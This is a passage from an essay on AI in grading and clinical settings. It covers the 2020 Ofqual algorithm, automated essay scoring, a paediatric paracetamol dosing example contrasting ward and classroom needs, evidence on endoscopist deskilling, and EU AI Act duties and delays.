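Suppose a school has 20 history pupils, and 10 per cent of its past pupils got an A. If q is 15 per cent, p is 10 per cent and r is 0.8, the formula gives 10 + 0.8 × (15 − 10) = 14 per cent, or about three pupils. Before some national adjustments, the three As would go to the pupils their teachers had ranked highest, after any who got an A*. If nobody at the school had ever got an A* and this year's pupils had similar earlier results, even the best pupil probably couldn't get one. If one pupil in twenty usually failed, the pupil ranked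 last was likely to fail, even if her teacher had predicted a C.

For groups of more than about 15 pupils, Ofqual used the teachers' rankings but ignored their grades. For very small groups it used the teachers' grades, and for those in between it used a mixture. This favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. *Towards responsible AI for education* (Hooshyar, Šír and colleagues, 2025) calls the episode an unsuccessful attempt to use AI and says that the grades were systematically biased against certain students and schools. The formula is arguably too simple to be called AI, but it raises the same problem as a more complicated program.

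Ofqual had a good reason to adjust the teachers' grades. Those grades would have given about 38 per cent of entries an A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019. Even honest predictions can produce grades that are too high overall. If five pupils each have a 60 per cent chance of a B, a teacher can reasonably predict a B for all five, although only three are likely to get it. Ofqual's national results were much closer to those of earlier years, which was fairer to pupils who had taken exams.

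But a sensible national total shows only how many pupils should get an A, and a girl who gets a B wants to know why she didn't get one. Ofqual published its method on results day and could explain her grade exactly. The explanation would consist of other pupils' results, their earlier exams and her place in a ranking. Apart from that ranking, it would include almost nothing about her own work, so it wouldn't justify her grade.

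Ordinary exams are unreliable too. Ofqual estimated in 2018 that, in English language and literature, a pupil had only about a 52 per cent chance of getting the grade a senior examiner would have given. But an examiner who gives a pupil a C has at least read her answers, and the pupil can ask for a re-mark.

In 2020 pupils had no exam papers that could be marked again. Only schools could appeal, and only on narrow grounds, such as a mistake in the data or a change at the school that made its past results a poor guide to that year's grades. Pupils couldn't appeal against their teachers' ranking or submit essays to show that they deserved a better grade. They could sit an exam in the autumn, but by then their university courses might have started. Just before results day, the government promised that marks in practice exams could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this two days after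 the results and withdrew them within hours.

The formula had lowered about 39 per cent of the teachers' grades in England. Pupils protested, and on 17 August, four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual agreed to give each pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. This restored many lost university places, but it sharply raised the share of top grades and left pupils with strict teachers at a disadvantage.

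### AI grading now

A program that marks a pupil's essay avoids the worst fault of the 2020 formula because it bases her grade on her own work. It could also be more consistent than a teacher who is tired from marking many essays. Kieser and colleagues imagine a physics teacher who wants to use such a program for a final exam. They think he may do so only if he understands how uncertain its marks are, has substantial evidence that they measure the right thing, and still takes responsibility for the final grade.

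In Texas, a scoring program has marked most written answers in the state's school tests since the 2023–24 school year. The state trained it on answers that people had marked, and it sends about a quarter of answers to human markers, including ones it is unsure about. Passing on uncertain answers is the kind of abstention that self-checking calls for. But in 2024 the Dallas school district asked for about 4,600 tests to be re-marked and reported that roughly 44 per cent received higher scores. Dallas chose tests whose scores it suspected were wrong, so this isn't the program's general error rate, but it does suggest that some pupils would have kept wrong scores if nobody had asked. Texas charges 50 dollars to re-mark a test unless the score goes up, which may deter families with a good case but little money.

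People also dispute what such programs measure. In 2014 Les Perelman, a retired director of writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program that produced pompous nonsense, and commercial scoring software gave its essays high marks. Language models would probably recognise that nonsense, but Hooshyar and colleagues cite research in which language models that assessed students' essays struggled with negation and with multilingual writing. Even if such a program agreed with human markers 95 per cent of the time, it might repeatedly disagree with them about the work of a pupil who was still learning English.

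Regulators have mostly tried to keep a person involved. Ofqual said in 2024 that exam boards would break its rules if they used AI as their only marker. The EU's AI Act treats most educational AI as high-risk and requires human oversight, though an amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027. Kieser and colleagues want the Act to distinguish more carefully between programs that grade final exams and programs that only give feedback on practice, because the paperwork might discourage schools from using the second kind. That is reasonable if the feedback has no effect on grades, but a practice program would become high-stakes if a school later used its scores to assign pupils to sets.

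Human oversight takes up teachers' time. Hooshyar and colleagues cite research by Selwyn and colleagues, who found that teachers spent a good deal of time reviewing and repairing what AI tools had produced. If a school counts on AI to reduce marking, it should subtract this review time from the hours it expects to save and include it in teachers' timetables.

In 2025, Massachusetts had to correct the scores of about 1,400 essays after a fault in the AI system that its testing contractor used. The state found out after a primary-school teacher in Lowell read some of her pupils' essays and saw that the scores didn't match them.

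## How the demands differ between a clinic and a classroom

A nurse on a children's ward asks an AI system how much paracetamol syrup to give a child who weighs 18 kg. The dose is 15 mg per kg, and the syrup contains 120 mg in every 5 mL. A nursing student asks the same question in class. The answer is

18 × 15 = 270 mg, and (270 / 120) × 5 = 11.25 mL.

The nurse should get this figure straight away, with the working and a reminder to check the weight. The student might learn more if the system asked her how many milligrams the child needs. If the system told them both only "11.25 mL", it would be right, but the nurse could not easily catch a mistake in the weight and the student would get no practice.

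### The dose on the ward

The system can easily check its arithmetic, but that won't reveal whether someone recorded the weight in pounds. An 18-pound child weighs about 8.2 kg and needs about 122 mg, or 5.1 mL, so 11.25 mL would be 2.2 times the right dose. One such dose would probably do no lasting harm. Four a day would total about 132 mg per kg instead of the correct 60, and several days at that level could damage the child's liver.

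Recalculating the dose can't reveal this error because every calculation starts from 18. The child's age might reveal it, since a child who weighs 18 kg is usually about five and one who weighs 18 pounds is usually a baby. If her record lists her age as eight months, the system should withhold the dose and ask the nurse to weigh her again. If the system doesn't have her age, it can display that the dose is for a child of 18 kg, or about 40 pounds, and a nurse holding a baby will probably notice the error.

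The nurse also needs to see which syrup the system assumed. Pharmacies sell a stronger one with 250 mg in 5 mL, and 11.25 mL of that would contain about 560 mg. She can compare the stated strength with the label in a few seconds. She can check every step of the calculation herself, so she doesn't need to know how the language model produced the figure.

The system should immediately change the dose if she corrects the weight, but not if she says only that the last shift gave 15 mL.

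### The dose in class

Suppose the student answers 2.25 mL. She has divided 270 by 120 and forgotten that the 120 mg is in 5 mL of syrup, not 1 mL. A tutoring program that can read her working might ask how much syrup contains 120 mg, and let her find the mistake.

The program could even give the child's weight as 18, with no unit, to test whether the student asks for one. Doing this to a nurse on a ward would be reckless. In class, however, a student who discovers that she has given an imaginary baby a double dose may remember for years to check the unit.

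An AI tutor that withholds the answer still has to get it right, or its hints will mislead the student. It also has to assess whether she can do the next calculation alone, which a hospital ward's system can usually ignore.

| | Nurse on the ward | Student in class |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checking | Do the weight, unit and syrup strength fit this child? | Is the tutor's solution right, and can she solve the next problem without it? |
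| Explanation | The dose and its working, short enough to check at the bedside | A hint towards the next step, and the full working once she has tried |
| Adjustment | A new dose when a fact changes | An easier hint, a worked example or a harder problem, depending on her mistakes |

### What makes the difference

Now suppose the student is on a hospital placement and a feverish child is waiting for the syrup. The student still needs to learn the method, but the child needs the right dose, so the system should give the student the dose for her supervisor to check. It can explain the method afterwards. The system's response should depend mainly on whether someone is about to act on the answer, even when the person asking is a student.

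A mistake also tends to do harm sooner in a clinic than in a classroom. In class she can cross out 2.25 and try again, but syrup is hard to remove once a child has swallowed it. She can therefore safely make mistakes in class, but if she copies answers all year, she may make her first real mistakes on patients.

The nurse can judge the system's answer, but the student is still learning how to. A wrong explanation can do more lasting damage in class, because the student may learn a bad method and use it for years. Like the nurse, a father at home with a sick child needs to know the dose now, but like the student, he may be unable to tell whether the answer is right. The system should do more of the checking for him, for example by asking the child's age and whether she has had any other medicine containing paracetamol.

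In this example, the patient is a child whose parents have to decide for her, and the student is an adult who chose her course, although people often think of patients as adults and pupils as children. If the student says she learns better from worked solutions, a tutor has less reason to refuse them than it would with a twelve-year-old. But she can't consent on behalf of the children she will treat later, so her college can still insist that she show she can calculate a dose unaided.

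The student came partly to practise working out doses, but for the feverish child that work is mostly delay. Some effort on a ward is still useful. Hospitals often have two nurses work out a child's dose separately so that one can catch the other's mistake, and that protection is lost if both copy the figure from the same screen. Not all effort helps the student, either. Spending ten minutes trying to log in to the tutor teaches her nothing about doses.

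A general-purpose chatbot often can't tell who is asking. Suppose that not telling someone with a sick child the dose is 50 times as bad as spoiling a student's exercise. By the same reasoning as in the abstention rule, the chatbot should withhold the answer only if the user is more than about 98 per cent likely to be a student. It should therefore usually give the dose and show the working.

### Where the contrast fails

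Some patients need to learn to make a decision themselves as well as be given the right one. A thirteen-year-old with type 1 diabetes has to match her insulin to what she eats. If she needs 1 unit for every 10 g of carbohydrate, a meal with 60 g calls for 6 units, before any correction for her blood sugar. An app could tell her this at every meal, but one day she will have to work it out without her phone. The app could ask for her own estimate before showing its answer when her blood sugar is steady, but it should just tell her what to do if her blood sugar is dangerously low.

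Students sometimes need a good decision too. In the UK, nursing students have to score 100 per cent on a test of medicine calculations before they qualify. If a marking program is set to accept 11.25 mL and rejects 11.3 mL, it could delay a student's career over a difference of 0.05 mL. The student needs the right mark, the reason for the original one, and a person who can change it, rather than a hint. A patient with a disputed diagnosis has similar needs.

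### When a patient and a trainee share a screen

In a teaching hospital, the same AI output may have to serve both a patient and a trainee. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI programs can draw a box around anything suspicious on the screen. The patient wants the doctor to find every growth, with or without the box, but a trainee also needs to learn to find them without it. Even an experienced doctor may experience deskilling, the loss of a skill after relying on a program for it.

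The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine comes from four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in about the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

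The study can't show that the program caused the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but it was largest at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those centres had just had a few unusually good months. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed.

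The results with the program switched on are also hard to interpret. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, more than they found without it in the same months but less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before it arrived. They may have become less attentive even with its help, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case deskilling would explain less of the fall. The difference between 25.3 and 28.4 per cent could also be due to chance.

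*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since looked for it and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI program, while they used it and after they lost it. These are the shares of patients in whom they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

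| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did clearly better or worse after losing the program than before using it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so any deskilling among them may have been temporary.

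This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a lasting loss among the inexperienced doctors. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the program was gone. On average, well over a year passed between their colonoscopies before the program and those after it. They might have been expected to improve in that time anyway, in which case finding no change could hide a loss.

The Norwegian results also illustrate a conflict between the interests of patients and trainees. Suppose a hospital switched the program off for 100 of an inexperienced doctor's colonoscopies so that she could practise without it. If the program accounts for the whole difference between 31.9 and 39.5 per cent, about 8 fewer patients would have a polyp of this size found. A student who struggles with a dose calculation in class bears the burden of her own practice. The doctor's practice would benefit her and the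 people she treats later, but the burden would fall on the patients whose polyps she missed.

Leaving the program on is best for today's patient, but a doctor who can't find polyps herself will also struggle to notice when the program has missed one. It would be better to do as much of the practice as possible on recorded or simulated colonoscopies, where nobody gets hurt, and to have an experienced doctor watching when a trainee works on a patient without AI.

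### Skills that trainees never acquire

Deskilling is the loss of a skill someone already has. All the doctors in the Norwegian trial had done at least 100 colonoscopies before it began, so it provides little evidence about people who have had AI from the start. Monnerat's *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education* summarises a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article by Ke and colleagues on what they call "never-skilling", in which trainees never acquire a skill because AI always does the work. According to Developments Today, Ke and colleagues distinguish this from "mis-skilling", in which students learn a program's mistakes.

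The BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) explains how this could happen with chest pain. In a study of over 42 million American emergency visits for chest pain, only 5.1 per cent of patients had acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, and more than half had a cause unrelated to the heart. So a doctor has to start by listing several possible explanations. If AI writes that list every time, trainees learn to review lists but never practise making one.

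That is plausible, and it resembles what happened to the Turkish students whose chatbot gave them answers. But Monnerat notes that there is no direct evidence yet of cause and effect among medical trainees, and calls never-skilling a risk model, not a proven phenomenon. One small study suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI did better colonoscopies later. With so few doctors, the difference may reflect individual ability more than training.

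Much probably depends on when the trainee sees the program's output. If a patient has chest pain, she could write down her own list of possible causes before seeing the program's, and the patient would benefit from both after a delay of a minute or two. If the heart tracing shows a likely heart attack, the program should alert her at once, and her supervisor can discuss it with her later. Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* describes a framework for such discussions, DEFT-AI, which covers the trainee's diagnosis, the evidence for it, feedback, teaching and advice on how to use AI.

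Delaying the AI's output is harder during a colonoscopy because the camera keeps moving. If the AI waited to draw a box around a polyp until the trainee had had a chance to notice it, she would still do some of the searching herself, but the hospital would have to test whether the delay made her miss more polyps.

### The EU's AI Act in clinics and classrooms

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties, apart from outright bans, on systems it calls high-risk, and medical and educational systems get this label in different ways. A medical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of medical devices that use AI. An educational system is high-risk if its purpose is on the list that Article 86 also uses. In education, the list covers admissions,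 grading, choosing a student's level of education, and detecting cheating in tests.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish between programs that help students learn and programs that help decide their grades. An AI tutor that gives the nursing student hints wouldn't be high-risk, but a program that marks her final calculation test would be. A learning assistant would also be high-risk if teachers were meant to use its reports when deciding her grade. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, so the marking program would still be high-risk if a lecturer approved each mark.

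This distinction seems sensible, and it is close to the one between an ability and a decision. But the list covers cheating only during tests, so the European Commission leaves out software that checks homework for plagiarism, even though a false accusation over an essay can harm a student as much as one over an exam.

A hospital program that used AI to calculate children's doses would probably be classed as high-risk if its maker intended it for that purpose. If a nurse instead asked a general chatbot that its maker hadn't intended for medical use, the child would face the same danger, but the rules for high-risk systems might not apply.

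The main duties are the same in both settings. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, explain the system's limits to the institutions that use it, and make it accurate enough for its purpose. They must also design it so that people can oversee it, and hospitals and schools must assign someone competent to do so. But an outside body has to assess the medical device, while the maker of a grading program can generally assess it itself. A public school also has to consider a grading program's effects on people's fundamental rights before using it, and the student may be able to ask for an explanation under Article 86 of the Act. Neither rule generally applies to medical devices.

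None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to check compliance.

Medical devices have the later date even though their errors can kill people quickly, but device law already requires makers to show that their products are safe before selling them. Grading programs face no comparable check in the meantime, so the delay probably matters more in schools.

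The medical device industry wanted to meet the AI requirements through device law alone. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that the deal behind the new law exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. The new law does let the Commission limit duplicate requirements where device law protects people equally well. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (2026) describes a separate December 2025 proposal that could remove medical devices from the Act's high-risk requirements altogether.

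Systems already in use by the new dates have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. A state college that counts as a public authority could therefore keep using an old program to mark calculation tests until then.
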